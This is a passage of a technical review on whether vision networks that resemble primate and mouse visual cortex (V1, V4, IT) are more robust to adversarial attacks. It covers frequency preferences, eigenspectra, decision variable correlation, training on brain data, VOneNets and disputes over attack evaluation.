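| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | 0.019 |

The spreads are standard deviations across the simulated experiments. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly drawn score from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would exceed one from the standard version about 88% of the time, but for ResNet-18 this would happen only about 64% of the time. The ResNet-18 was trained on smaller perturbations, with an L2 limit about a quarter of the ResNet-50's, which may be why its preferences shifted less.

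Adversarial training mainly added units that preferred stripes in the middle of the tested range, around 3 cycles per degree. Unlike V1, even the robust networks kept many units that preferred the finest stripes tested.

Across all 40 networks in the study, the frequency score correlated with robust accuracy at 0.544 and with V1 predictivity at 0.663. Both correlations are consistent with a shared cause, but they are weaker than the 0.772 correlation between robust accuracy and V1 predictivity that the shared cause is supposed to explain.

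### What remains after controlling for frequency

Kong and colleagues don't report how much of that 0.772 the frequency score accounts for, but their three published correlations are enough to calculate it. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a straight-line fit to a third can predict. With R for robust accuracy, V for V1 predictivity and F for the frequency score, it is

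$$r_{RV\cdot F} = \frac{r_{RV} - r_{RF}\,r_{VF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RF}^2)(1-r_{VF}^2)}} = \frac{0.772 - 0.544 \times 0.663}{\sqrt{(1-0.544^2)(1-0.663^2)}} \approx 0.65$$

Holding frequency score constant lowers the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness only from 0.77 to 0.65, or from 0.70 to 0.53 with the values from ridge regression (0.696, 0.624 and 0.565). Holding V1 predictivity constant lowers the correlation between frequency score and robustness more, from 0.54 to 0.07, or from 0.62 to 0.39 with the ridge values. V1 predictivity seems to capture most of the information about robustness in the frequency score, as well as some that the frequency score lacks.

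However, controlling for an imprecise measure of a shared cause can't remove all of that cause's influence. If only 70% of the variation in frequency scores reflected real differences in how networks use fine detail, and the rest was unrelated error, then controlling for a perfect measure would give a partial correlation between brain-likeness and robustness of about 0.55. If the share were 47%, the partial correlation would be zero.

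Averaging 1,000 draws removes most of the sampling error, but the score is a crude measure in other ways. It covers a single layer and records only the frequency each unit responds to most strongly, not how strongly the unit responds to others. It also measures resemblance to V1 rather than coarseness, so a network whose units responded most strongly to much coarser patterns than V1 neurons do would score badly.

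Mixing networks with and without robustness training is another problem. If that training raised robust accuracy and V1 predictivity in two unrelated ways, the difference between the groups could keep the partial correlation high even if the two properties were unrelated within each group. The partial correlation of 0.65 therefore shows that this frequency score doesn't explain the association, but fine detail could still be the cause.

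### What robust networks rely on

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested how frequencies affect a network's decisions, rather than how its units are tuned. In one test, they found the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer and examined its frequencies, since this perturbation uses the patterns to which the network is most sensitive. The half-power frequency is the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies.

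The other test uses hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different category. As the cut-off between low and high frequencies rises, the network switches from the category of the high-frequency photograph to that of the low-frequency one. The cut-off at which it switches is called the reversal frequency, and it is lower for networks that rely on coarse detail.

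Li and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, including seven trained for adversarial robustness. All the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies tended to withstand larger perturbations. The same trend appeared in a smaller set of ImageNet networks.

A fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet-18 also made it more robust. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a pattern of f cycles per pixel by

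$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

With the chosen σ of 1.5, about 64% of a pattern with ten pixels per cycle gets through, but only about 6% of one with four pixels per cycle. The attacker therefore has to use coarser patterns or much larger changes.

The explanation looks weaker for the two networks that Li and colleagues trained with V1 recordings. One learned to represent images as mouse V1 does, and the other learned to predict macaque V1 responses while classifying images. The table compares each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Half-power frequencies are in cycles per pixel, and reversal frequencies are fractions of the highest frequency an image can contain.

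| V1 data used in training | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 | 0.442 to 0.316 | 0.528 to 0.371 |
| Macaque | 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 | 0.316 to 0.306 | 0.426 to 0.376 |

The macaque data raised the smallest successful perturbation by more than a third but barely changed the half-power frequency. Li and colleagues suspect that macaque V1 also encodes robust features that aren't coarse. They estimate that mouse V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image at the image size shown to the mice, compared with about 16.3 for macaques. The two networks also differed in architecture and training images, so the species comparison is only rough. Still, the V1 scores that correlate with robustness come from macaques, the species for which the frequency explanation is weaker.

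### Using coarse detail without ignoring fine detail

A network can recognise objects from coarse detail and still react strongly to fine detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a network trained on low-frequency information. Like an adversarially trained network, it relied on low frequencies to classify images, but it had no resistance to PGD. This is probably because training without fine detail does not teach a network to suppress its responses to it. A fixed blur layer differs because it also removes fine detail from the attacker's images.

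In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, training on a mix of blurred and sharp images widened the range of spatial frequencies from which networks could recognise objects. Such training therefore doesn't necessarily make a network ignore fine detail either.

People don't rely mainly on the coarsest detail. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to low-contrast photographs in one narrow frequency band at a time. For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% in a 16-category task. Noise disrupted the 14 human participants mainly within a "human channel" of about 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is one octave wide (a doubling of frequency). The channels of the 76 networks were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore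 disrupted the networks.

Stronger adversarial training improved robustness but widened the channel further. This widening is compatible with the finding that robust networks rely on low frequencies, because a channel can widen by including more coarse detail. But it also means adversarial training doesn't give networks a human-like preference for certain frequencies.

Subramanian and colleagues also report that the channel's width, centre and sensitivity to noise together explained 66% of the variance in robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks. Those networks were about ten versions of one ResNet-50, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variance in a sample of ten by chance. Across all 76 networks, only sensitivity to noise was significantly related to robustness.

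*Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) also found that its biologically inspired networks used low frequencies less than adversarially trained ones did, and that their accuracy rose most when middle frequencies were added back to the images. Networks can evidently gain some robustness with quite different frequency preferences.

### Changing the preference directly

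Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether frequency preference causes robustness. They began with control networks and ResNet-18s trained to match human brain scans from seven visual areas. Some of the brain-trained networks were much more robust than an ordinary one, and their frequency preferences seemed to explain why. Across ten networks, the gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of perturbation power in the human channel and 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles per image. Its correlation with the share in the finest octave, 56 to 112 cycles per image, was −0.81.

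They then gave new networks similar preferences without using brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band of frequencies intact and scrambled the phases of the others. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every stripe pattern but shifts the stripes at random, so the scrambled frequencies no longer show the shape of the object. These images still contain fine detail, but the network can learn that it is useless. They trained five networks per condition to measure how much the results varied by chance.

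The correlations were poor evidence of cause. Pushing networks towards the human channel made them less robust, and pushing harder reduced robustness further. Networks pushed towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary networks or slightly more so, although their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-trained networks. Pushing networks towards both bands also reduced robustness. Coarse detail does contribute to robustness, since scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it, and by more than scrambling the human channel did.

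When Shao and colleagues filtered out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, robustness didn't improve, even with a low-frequency bias. Training on low-frequency information had also failed to improve robustness earlier. Shao and colleagues are cautious about the benefit of blur layers because these layers also change the gradients that an attack follows.

These results are strong evidence that a learned preference for coarse detail isn't the main reason the brain-trained networks are robust. The results come from one small architecture, 50 image categories and PGD attacks, so other networks might benefit more from such a preference.

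The experiment provides less evidence about V1 similarity. Most of the networks with altered frequency preferences were no more brain-like than ordinary ones, and the best low-frequency condition improved V1 similarity only modestly. But Shao and colleagues measured similarity in the layer just before the classifier, using scans from one person. V1 scores usually come from much earlier layers, where a preference for coarse patterns could still improve the match.

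### Fine detail in the eigenspectrum

Spatial frequency may be too narrow a definition of fine detail. The eigenspectrum gives a broader one, because it shows how much of a network's response variance goes to small distinctions of any kind. The higher its exponent α, the faster variance falls from one principal component to the next. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) found an exponent of about 1 in mouse V1. It persisted when they removed the usual excess of low frequencies from natural images, so it wasn't simply inherited from the statistics of those images.

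Small differences in α greatly change how variance is spread across components. Component 1,000 has 100^−α times the variance of component 10, which is 1% if α is 1 and 10% if α is 0.5. The first ten components hold about 39% of the variance in the first 1,000 if α is 1, but only 8% if it is 0.5.

A simplified derivation shows why, in theory, slow decay could make responses fragile. Suppose that images vary along d dimensions and that each component responds as a wave across this space of images. The number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k to the power of d, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n to the power of 1/d. Finer waves change faster as the image changes, and the average squared rate of change of the whole response is proportional to

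$$\sum_{n} n^{-\alpha}\, n^{2/d}$$

This sum stays finite only if α exceeds 1 + 2/d. Natural images vary along many dimensions, so the limit is close to 1. In Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019), Stringer compared a code below the limit to a jagged coastline, where a short step can change everything. The exponent measured in mouse V1 was 1.04, according to MouseLand's *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, a summary by the research group.

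The theory doesn't directly predict robust accuracy. A real network has finitely many units, so its responses can't change without limit. An eigenspectrum computed from ordinary photographs also misses the network's sensitivity to patterns that hardly vary across photographs. Even for brains, the link between a low exponent and fragility is disputed. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that a population's coding of its input need not get worse when its responses become highly sensitive. They propose instead that V1's exponent reflects a balance between energy use and coding efficiency.

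The data from networks are mixed too. Robustness training generally raised the exponent of a given architecture. But across Kong and colleagues' 40 networks, the correlation between the exponent and robust accuracy was only 0.362, which accounts for 13% of the variance. With ridge regression, the correlation fell to 0.159 and was no longer significant. The regression affects which layer counts as most V1-like but not the exponent of any layer, so the result depends on the choice of layer.

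A single exponent may also be too simple to describe a network's spectrum. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) found that network spectra followed one power law for early components and another for later ones. It links the weak robustness of ordinarily trained networks to slow decay in the later components.

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, changed the exponent directly by adding a penalty to the training loss:

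$$\beta\,\lvert \alpha - \alpha_{\text{target}} \rvert$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits were most robust with exponents of about 2 to 3, well above V1's. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was most robust at around 3, although it classified unaltered images best at lower values. The same convolutional design had no clear best exponent on digits. There, a strong penalty helped against PGD but not against a one-step attack, which raises the possibility that the penalty had made the gradients less useful to PGD.

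All these networks were small, and Gerum and colleagues didn't test ImageNet. If the pattern holds for larger networks, robustness and similarity to V1 would rise together only while exponents are below 1, as they were in both of Kong and colleagues' matched pairs. Above 1, a steeper spectrum could make a network more robust but less like V1.

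## Whether the association extends to V4 and IT

Most of the evidence linking brain-likeness to robustness comes from V1. But an attack on a classifier changes the object label it outputs, and primates represent objects mainly in V4 and IT. A network's match to V1 may reveal little about its match to these later areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine convolutional networks with human brain scans. The networks that matched V1 better did not match IT significantly better. The correlation was 0.25, but with only nine networks the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

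Direct tests on the later areas give conflicting results. Adversarial training raised one transformer's scores for V4 and IT, and adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched human brain scans better than the original did. But robust classifiers matched monkeys no better than ordinary classifiers did on which images they treated as clear or doubtful examples of a category.

### How decision variable correlation works

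Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures how closely two observers agree image by image. Two observers who both tell cars from boats perfectly, for example, may still disagree about which cars look most like boats. Qian, Geisler and Wei used DVC in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) to compare networks with two macaques.

The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds, 400 from each of eight categories. Each monkey's data came from 100 neurons in V4 and IT combined, with responses averaged over 50 presentations of each image. For each network, the researchers used the layer just before the final classifier. They then compared two "observers", each a monkey or a network, in five steps.

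1. Take two categories, such as cars and boats, and reduce each observer's responses to 25 principal components. Some network layers have millions of values, so a classifier fitted directly to the 800 images would be unstable.
2. Find the axis that best separates the two categories, using linear discriminant analysis. This method picks the direction with the largest gap between the categories relative to the spread within them.
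3. Project each image onto the axis. Its position is the decision variable. Images near the two ends are clear cars or clear boats, and those near the middle are uncertain.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables within each category. If the correlation covered cars and boats together, it would be high simply because both observers can tell them apart.
5. Correct for noise, and average the results over all pairs of categories.

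For the noise correction, the researchers split each monkey's neurons and each network's units into two halves and computed a decision variable from each half. If A₁ and A₂ come from one observer and B₁ and B₂ from the other, the corrected value is

$$\text{DVC} = \frac{\left[\rho(A_1,B_1)\,\rho(A_1,B_2)\,\rho(A_2,B_1)\,\rho(A_2,B_2)\right]^{1/4}}{\left[\rho(A_1,A_2)\,\rho(B_1,B_2)\right]^{1/2}}$$

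where ρ is an ordinary correlation. The top line averages the agreement between observers, and the bottom line measures how well each observer agrees with itself. Suppose that the correlations between a monkey and a network are all 0.2, that the monkey's halves correlate at 0.5 and that the network's correlate at 0.9. The DVC is then 0.2 divided by 0.67, or about 0.30.

Unlike neural predictivity, DVC needs no fitted map from the network to the neurons. It also ignores response differences unrelated to the category. When Qian and colleagues simulated two observers that shared task-irrelevant fluctuations, the fluctuations dominated the score from representational similarity analysis but hardly affected DVC.

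### Robust networks agree with each other, not with monkeys

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| Raw image pixels with each monkey | 0.15 and 0.20 |

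The standard networks agreed with the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys agreed with each other. Some of that agreement is trivial, since unprocessed pixels agree with the monkeys at 0.15 to 0.20. The monkeys agreed with each other more closely in V4 alone (0.63) than in IT alone (0.41).

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. The trend also appeared with 10 or 50 principal components and in recordings from another monkey, where the correlation was −0.84. Less accurate networks may keep more of the pixel-level cues that the monkeys' neurons also carry.

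Qian and colleagues took their adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. They refer to nine, although their table lists ten. They compared these with 15 representative standard networks and described the result as a slight decrease in similarity to V4 and IT. The gap between the robust networks and all 43 standard ones is 0.02, less than half the spread among the standard ones, so similarity did not improve, though the decrease is too small to show clear harm.

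The result looks somewhat worse for robust networks after accounting for clean accuracy. The ten listed robust networks average 70% on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 76% for the 43 standard ones. If the ±0.05 is a standard deviation, the trend among standard networks predicts a DVC of about 0.32 at 70% accuracy, which is 0.05 above what the robust networks achieved. This adjustment is valid only if accuracy itself, rather than the networks' age or design, causes the trend. Comparing matched pairs of robust and standard networks would avoid that problem.

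DVC also barely separated the robust networks from one another. Their robust accuracy ranged from 25% to 60%, but their similarity to the monkeys varied by only about 0.02.

Adversarial training made networks more like each other but not more like monkeys. The robust networks agreed with each other (0.69) more than the two monkeys did, while their agreement with standard networks fell sharply. Qian and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks converge on a common solution despite their different architectures. Shared training methods probably contributed, because six of the ten networks came from two research projects.

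The monkey data are also limited because they come from two animals that viewed the images passively, and the categories may not matter to monkeys as they do to people. The researchers compared each network's last layer with V4 and IT combined, though an earlier layer might have matched V4 better.

### A transformer with the top V4 score

The best evidence that adversarial training improves the match to V4 and IT comes from the transformer that Berrios and Deza entered in the 2022 Brain-Score competition. Its V4 score was the highest of any model on the platform at the time. They trained it on adversarial images, and on rotated images so that it would recognise objects at any angle. They also scored versions with only one kind of extra training or neither, so readers can estimate how much each contributed.

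| Training | V4 score | IT score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.478 | 0.484 | 83.05% |
| Rotation | 0.495 | 0.503 | 79.22% |
| Adversarial | 0.508 | 0.519 | 64.60% |
| Adversarial and rotation | 0.514 | 0.531 | 73.53% |

Adversarial training raised the V4 score by 0.030 by itself, but by only 0.019 when added to rotation training. It therefore accounted for 53% to 83% of the total V4 gain of 0.036, depending on which type of training is added first. Its share of the IT gain was 60% to 74%. The version with both kinds of training was also the most robust of the four under PGD attacks with 10 or 20 steps.

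Adversarial training wasn't needed to beat the other competitors on V4. They all scored between 0.475 and 0.485, so the version with rotation training alone would have beaten them too. The scores also come from only one network of each kind.

The gains from adversarial training are too small to make V4 scores a reliable guide to robustness across architectures. An ordinary AlexNet scored 0.443 on V4, and this transformer scored 0.035 higher without any adversarial training, a slightly larger difference than adversarial training made. An adversarially trained ResNet50 with a simulated V1 scored 0.471, below the transformer with ordinary training, although the ResNet50 was probably more robust.

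### Adversarially trained CLIP and human brain scans

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, which Bok, Waseda and colleagues released in July 2026, gives the largest improvements. They compared the standard CLIP image network with four versions that had further, adversarial training. Two used a method called FARE, which trains the network to give a perturbed image the same representation that the original CLIP gives the unperturbed image. If φ is the network being trained and φ₀ is the original, the training minimises

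$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where z is the perturbed version of image x. The other two used TeCoA, which trains the network to match perturbed images with the right text. The number after each name in the table below gives the L-infinity limit used in training, so FARE-4 means 4/255.

The functional MRI data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and the Generic Object Decoding dataset (GOD). The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with the scans from four people in NSD. They also fitted a linear map from the scans to each network's representations, then tested how often the map's output was closest to the representation of the image the person had seen. For GOD, the test images came from categories absent from the training data.

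| Network | Representational similarity, NSD | Correct image ranked first, NSD | Correct image ranked first, GOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.285 | 20% | 29% |
| FARE-2 | 0.350 | 30% | 34% |
| FARE-4 | 0.366 | 33% | 37% |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.386 | 27% | 42% |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.425 | 30% | 52% |

Every robust version beat standard CLIP on all three measures. The similarity scores rose in each of the four people, and stronger adversarial training raised them further. On GOD, the best version ranked the correct image first for about 26 of the 50 test images, up from about 15. The pattern mostly held when the researchers fitted the map by ridge regression, although accuracies were all much lower. FARE-4 was the exception on GOD, scoring 6% compared with 8% for standard CLIP.

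Retrieval is an indirect measure of brain-likeness, because it also depends on how easy a network's representations are to tell apart. The representational similarity scores, which avoid this problem, also rose. TeCoA's larger gain in similarity may come partly from its extra training with text, since the comparison included no version with the same training on unperturbed images. FARE gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of robustness, because its training target is the original network's output.

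However, the study doesn't show whether robust CLIP matches V4 or IT better. Bok and colleagues selected NSD measurements by their reliability, without dividing them by brain region, and used the whole visual cortex in GOD. Early visual areas could account for much of the improvement.

### When most networks score about the same

Even if robustness and similarity to IT were closely related, the relationship might not appear in IT scores, because they barely differ between networks. Storrs and colleagues tested networks ranging from AlexNet to the 201-layer DenseNet on brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images. They used representational similarity analysis, and also fitted each network to the brain data by reweighting 100 principal components in every layer and then the layers themselves. They tested the fitted networks on people and images left out of the fit.

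Fitting, which reweighted the networks' components, raised the average share of explainable variance that the networks captured from 21% to 48%. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation between people. Afterwards, every pair was statistically equivalent by that standard. IT scores had no significant relationship with ImageNet accuracy, although the rate at which networks left the right category out of their top five guesses ranged from 4.9% to 20.9%.

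A small spread wouldn't matter if the scores were exact, because correlations don't depend on scale. The trouble is that measurement error doesn't shrink along with the real differences. If the real scores have a standard deviation of s across networks and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the observed correlation with robustness is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}}$$

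If the true correlation were 0.85, the observed correlation would be 0.76 if the real differences between models' IT scores were twice as large as the measurement error, 0.60 if they were equal to it, and 0.38 if they were half as large. The relationship between IT and robustness could therefore be strong even if the observed correlation is weak, but the noisy scores would still predict robustness poorly.

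Similar scores don't mean that the networks are similar. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, examined how 32 networks predicted neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT. They split each network's prediction error across the principal components of its responses, then described the result by a radius R, the overall size of these errors, and a dimension D, roughly the number of components that share them. The total error is

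$$E = R\sqrt{D}$$

A network with R = 0.1 and D = 9 has a total error of 0.3, and so does one with R = 0.05 and D = 36. The first network's errors are larger but fall on fewer components. The networks in the study varied widely in R and D even when their total errors were close. Any of these differences might be related to robustness without affecting the usual score.

### Why the studies disagree

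The V4 and IT scores on Brain-Score depend on how well a network predicts any variation in neural responses, while DVC depends only on variation that helps to separate categories. Adversarial training might improve predictions of how neurons respond to an object's position or outline, for example, without bringing the network's category evidence closer to the monkeys'. Consistent with this explanation, adversarial training alone raised the V4 and IT scores of Berrios and Deza's transformer but lowered its score for matching behaviour from 0.500 to 0.441. The transformer's lower accuracy could also explain that drop.

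This can't be the whole explanation, though. Representational similarity analysis doesn't single out category evidence, yet its results correlated with DVC on the same monkey data. In a version that compared whole categories, more accurate networks were also less like the monkeys.

The choice of layer may matter as much. Berrios and Deza took their V4 and IT scores from the middle of the transformer, and used the same layer for V1, V2 and V4. DVC was computed at the last layer before the classifier. Adversarial training could make the middle of a network more brain-like without making the end more so. Computing DVC at several layers of the four transformers would help separate this explanation from the previous one.

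In IT recordings, Prince and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was the better guide to targeted image changes, which is compatible with the DVC result. Reznik and colleagues point out that images designed with a robust network can influence brains and behaviour even if the network only partly matches the brain.

Differences between recording methods are a less convincing explanation. Functional MRI covers whole areas but averages over many neurons, while electrodes sample very few. Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, warns that small samples may miss much of the information if the cortex spreads it across a large population, which might hide a real improvement in the monkey data. But McNeal and Ratan Murty also used scans from NSD, and their adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted high-level visual areas about as well as standard networks. And in the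 144-model study, robustness was more closely associated with higher scores on V4 and IT benchmarks than on functional MRI benchmarks.

Adversarial training may increase similarity to the brain more for CLIP than for an image classifier. CLIP is trained to match images to text, so its representation can omit visual detail that captions rarely mention but the brain represents. Adversarial training may shift the representation towards that detail. Nobody has yet reported DVC for a robust version of CLIP. The standard version was among the 13 networks trained on larger datasets, whose average similarity to the monkeys was the lowest of the three groups.

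A simpler possibility is that the improvement with CLIP comes mainly from early visual areas. Canatar and colleagues found that adversarial training brought the principal components of networks' responses closer to activity in early visual cortex, which agrees with the evidence from V1. Because the CLIP study combined early and late areas, an improvement in the early ones alone could have raised its overall scores. Separate results for V1, V4 and the higher areas would show whether the improvement was limited to early areas.

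## What the direction of the association implies

Adversarial training raises V1 predictivity, so it must account for part of the association between brain-likeness and robustness. Making a network more brain-like may also make it more robust. Several groups have tested this by training networks on brain data, or building a model of a brain area into them, and then subjecting them to adversarial attacks.

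### Four explanations and their predictions

Brain-like features might make a network more robust by leaving an attacker less to exploit. Alternatively, robustness training might make networks more brain-like as a side effect. A third property, such as responding only gradually as an image changes, might produce both. Or the association might depend on which models and measures researchers chose.

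| Explanation | Train for robustness | Train on brain data | Control for a shared property | Change the brain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain similarity produces robustness | Brain scores may or may not rise | Robustness rises, and by more than with a non-brain target | Association remains, unless the property is how brain similarity protects a network | Association remains if the new score captures the relevant similarity |
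| Robustness training produces brain similarity | Brain scores rise | Robustness doesn't change | Association remains between robust and standard networks, but not within each group | Association remains if robustness training also raises the new score |
| A third property produces both | Brain scores rise if the training changes the property | Robustness rises if the training changes the property, and a non-brain target can work as well | Association disappears | Association remains only if the new score reflects the property |
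| Choice of models and measures | No consistent change | No consistent change | No clear prediction | Association weakens or reverses |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The V1 gains that Kong and colleagues found in matched pairs fit the second and third best, but are also compatible with the first. Frequency preference accounted for little of the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness, which counts against it as the third property, though the measure was crude. The choice of score also matters, since adversarially trained networks were no closer to monkeys in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*.

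Training models on brain data is the best way to distinguish the first explanation from the second. To distinguish the first from the third, the experiment also needs a control target that contains no information about the brain.

### Training a network towards mouse V1

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings from mouse V1 as a training target. They chose mice because genetic tools allow recordings from about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs, 100 of them ten times each and the rest once.

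Neurons' responses to a single viewing are very noisy, so the researchers trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's running speed and its pupils. They used these predictions in place of the recordings. They then computed how similar the predicted responses were for pairs of the 5,000 images shown once, and averaged the similarities over eight recording sessions.

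They then trained ResNet-18s to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while reproducing those similarities in one or more layers. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij})\right]^2$$

where S is the similarity between the responses to images i and j, and α sets how strongly training pulls the network towards the mouse. The arctanh function stretches out similarities close to 1 or −1. Some control networks had a shuffled version of the mouse similarities as their target. Others had the similarities from the layer of VGG19, an ordinary network, that earlier work had found most like V1.

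For each of 1,000 test images, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the model's classification. They used PGD for L-infinity and, for L2, an attack that follows the boundary between the model's categories. They tuned both attacks separately for every model. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, with L-infinity sizes converted to brightness levels.

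| Training target | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 similarities | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The mouse target raised the median by 36% for L-infinity and 44% for L2. The shuffled target, which has no information about which images look alike to a mouse, still produced about half of each gain, so only the other half can come from anything specific to mouse V1. Adversarial training is far more effective, with a median of 7.4 brightness levels according to the figure Li and colleagues cite.

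Even the half that depends on the mouse data may not depend on biology. *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that the similarities from the mouse model correlate highly with similarities between the images' raw pixels. Networks trained with a target computed from the images alone, instead of the neural target, also became more robust to attackers who could only query them. Training on the mouse data may therefore have mainly made the network respond similarly to images with similar pixels.

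*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) points to a similar problem in two other studies that trained networks on V1 data, where noise with similar statistics produced comparable gains in performance. The paper extends the training to V1, V4 and IT, with a separate layer for each area.

### A simulated V1 at the front of the network

A network trained to match neural recordings can do so in unintended ways. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues avoided this by building a V1 model with fixed weights into the network. Their VOneNets replace the first block of an ordinary CNN with 512 Gabor filters at each location, with properties based on measurements of macaque V1. Half of the filters behave like V1's simple cells, which respond only when the light and dark bars of a grating fall in the right places, and half like complex cells, which respond wherever the bars fall. The rest of the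 network then trains on ImageNet as usual.

The front end also adds random noise to each response, with a variance about equal to the average spike count, as in real V1 neurons. The simulation uses a 25-millisecond window of activity, in which the average response to an image is 0.324 spikes. The noise on such a response has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is nearly twice the response.

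| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With simulated V1, no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| With simulated V1 and noise | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The full front end tripled the ResNet50's robust accuracy, almost to the level of adversarial training, while reducing ordinary accuracy much less than adversarial training did. AlexNet and CORnet-S, a small network with recurrent connections, also became more robust.

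Most of the gain depends on the noise: a version without it lost 30.6 of the 34.7 percentage points. But the noise and the filters evidently work together, because when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, they got less than half of the full front end's improvement, averaged over attacked and corrupted images.

Other changes to the front end provide less support for the idea that closeness to V1 protects the network. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform ranges instead of the measured V1 distributions changed robust accuracy by only 0.4 ± 0.8 points. Removing the filters for fine patterns, above 2 cycles per degree, lowered it by 3.8 points, but should have raised it if robustness came from a preference for coarse detail.

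### The dispute over its evaluation

Hoak and colleagues couldn't run AutoAttack on the seven VOneNets in their collection, so they suggested that earlier results might have overestimated the robustness of such networks.

The 2020 study, however, took precautions against mistaking a failed attack for robustness. The researchers wrote the noise in a form that lets gradients pass through it, and averaged ten gradients at every PGD step. Accuracy fell steadily to 0% as the perturbations grew, and attacks with more steps reduced accuracy more, so two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed were absent.

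The strongest evidence against the criticism comes from a network trained with noise but attacked and tested without it. Its output was the same every time, so noisy gradients couldn't have protected it, yet it kept more than half of the gain in robustness. Training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. The rest of the gain is less certain, because averaging ten gradients reduces their random error only by a factor of about 3.2 (√10), and an attacker who averaged many more might do better.

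AutoAttack also has a version for networks with random responses. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) ran it on a VOneNet with a small three-layer back end, trained on CIFAR-10. They allowed an L-infinity change of 8/255, which is 8 to 32 times the limits used in 2020.

| First stage of the network | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
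| Simulated V1 without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters with neural noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack was the weaker attack on the noisy networks, so running it on the seven VOneNets in the 144-model study might not have exposed any overestimate of their robustness. Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower figure for each network is the better estimate. By that measure, the VOneNet had a robust accuracy of 9.5%, about chance for ten categories, while the adversarially trained network had 26.2%.

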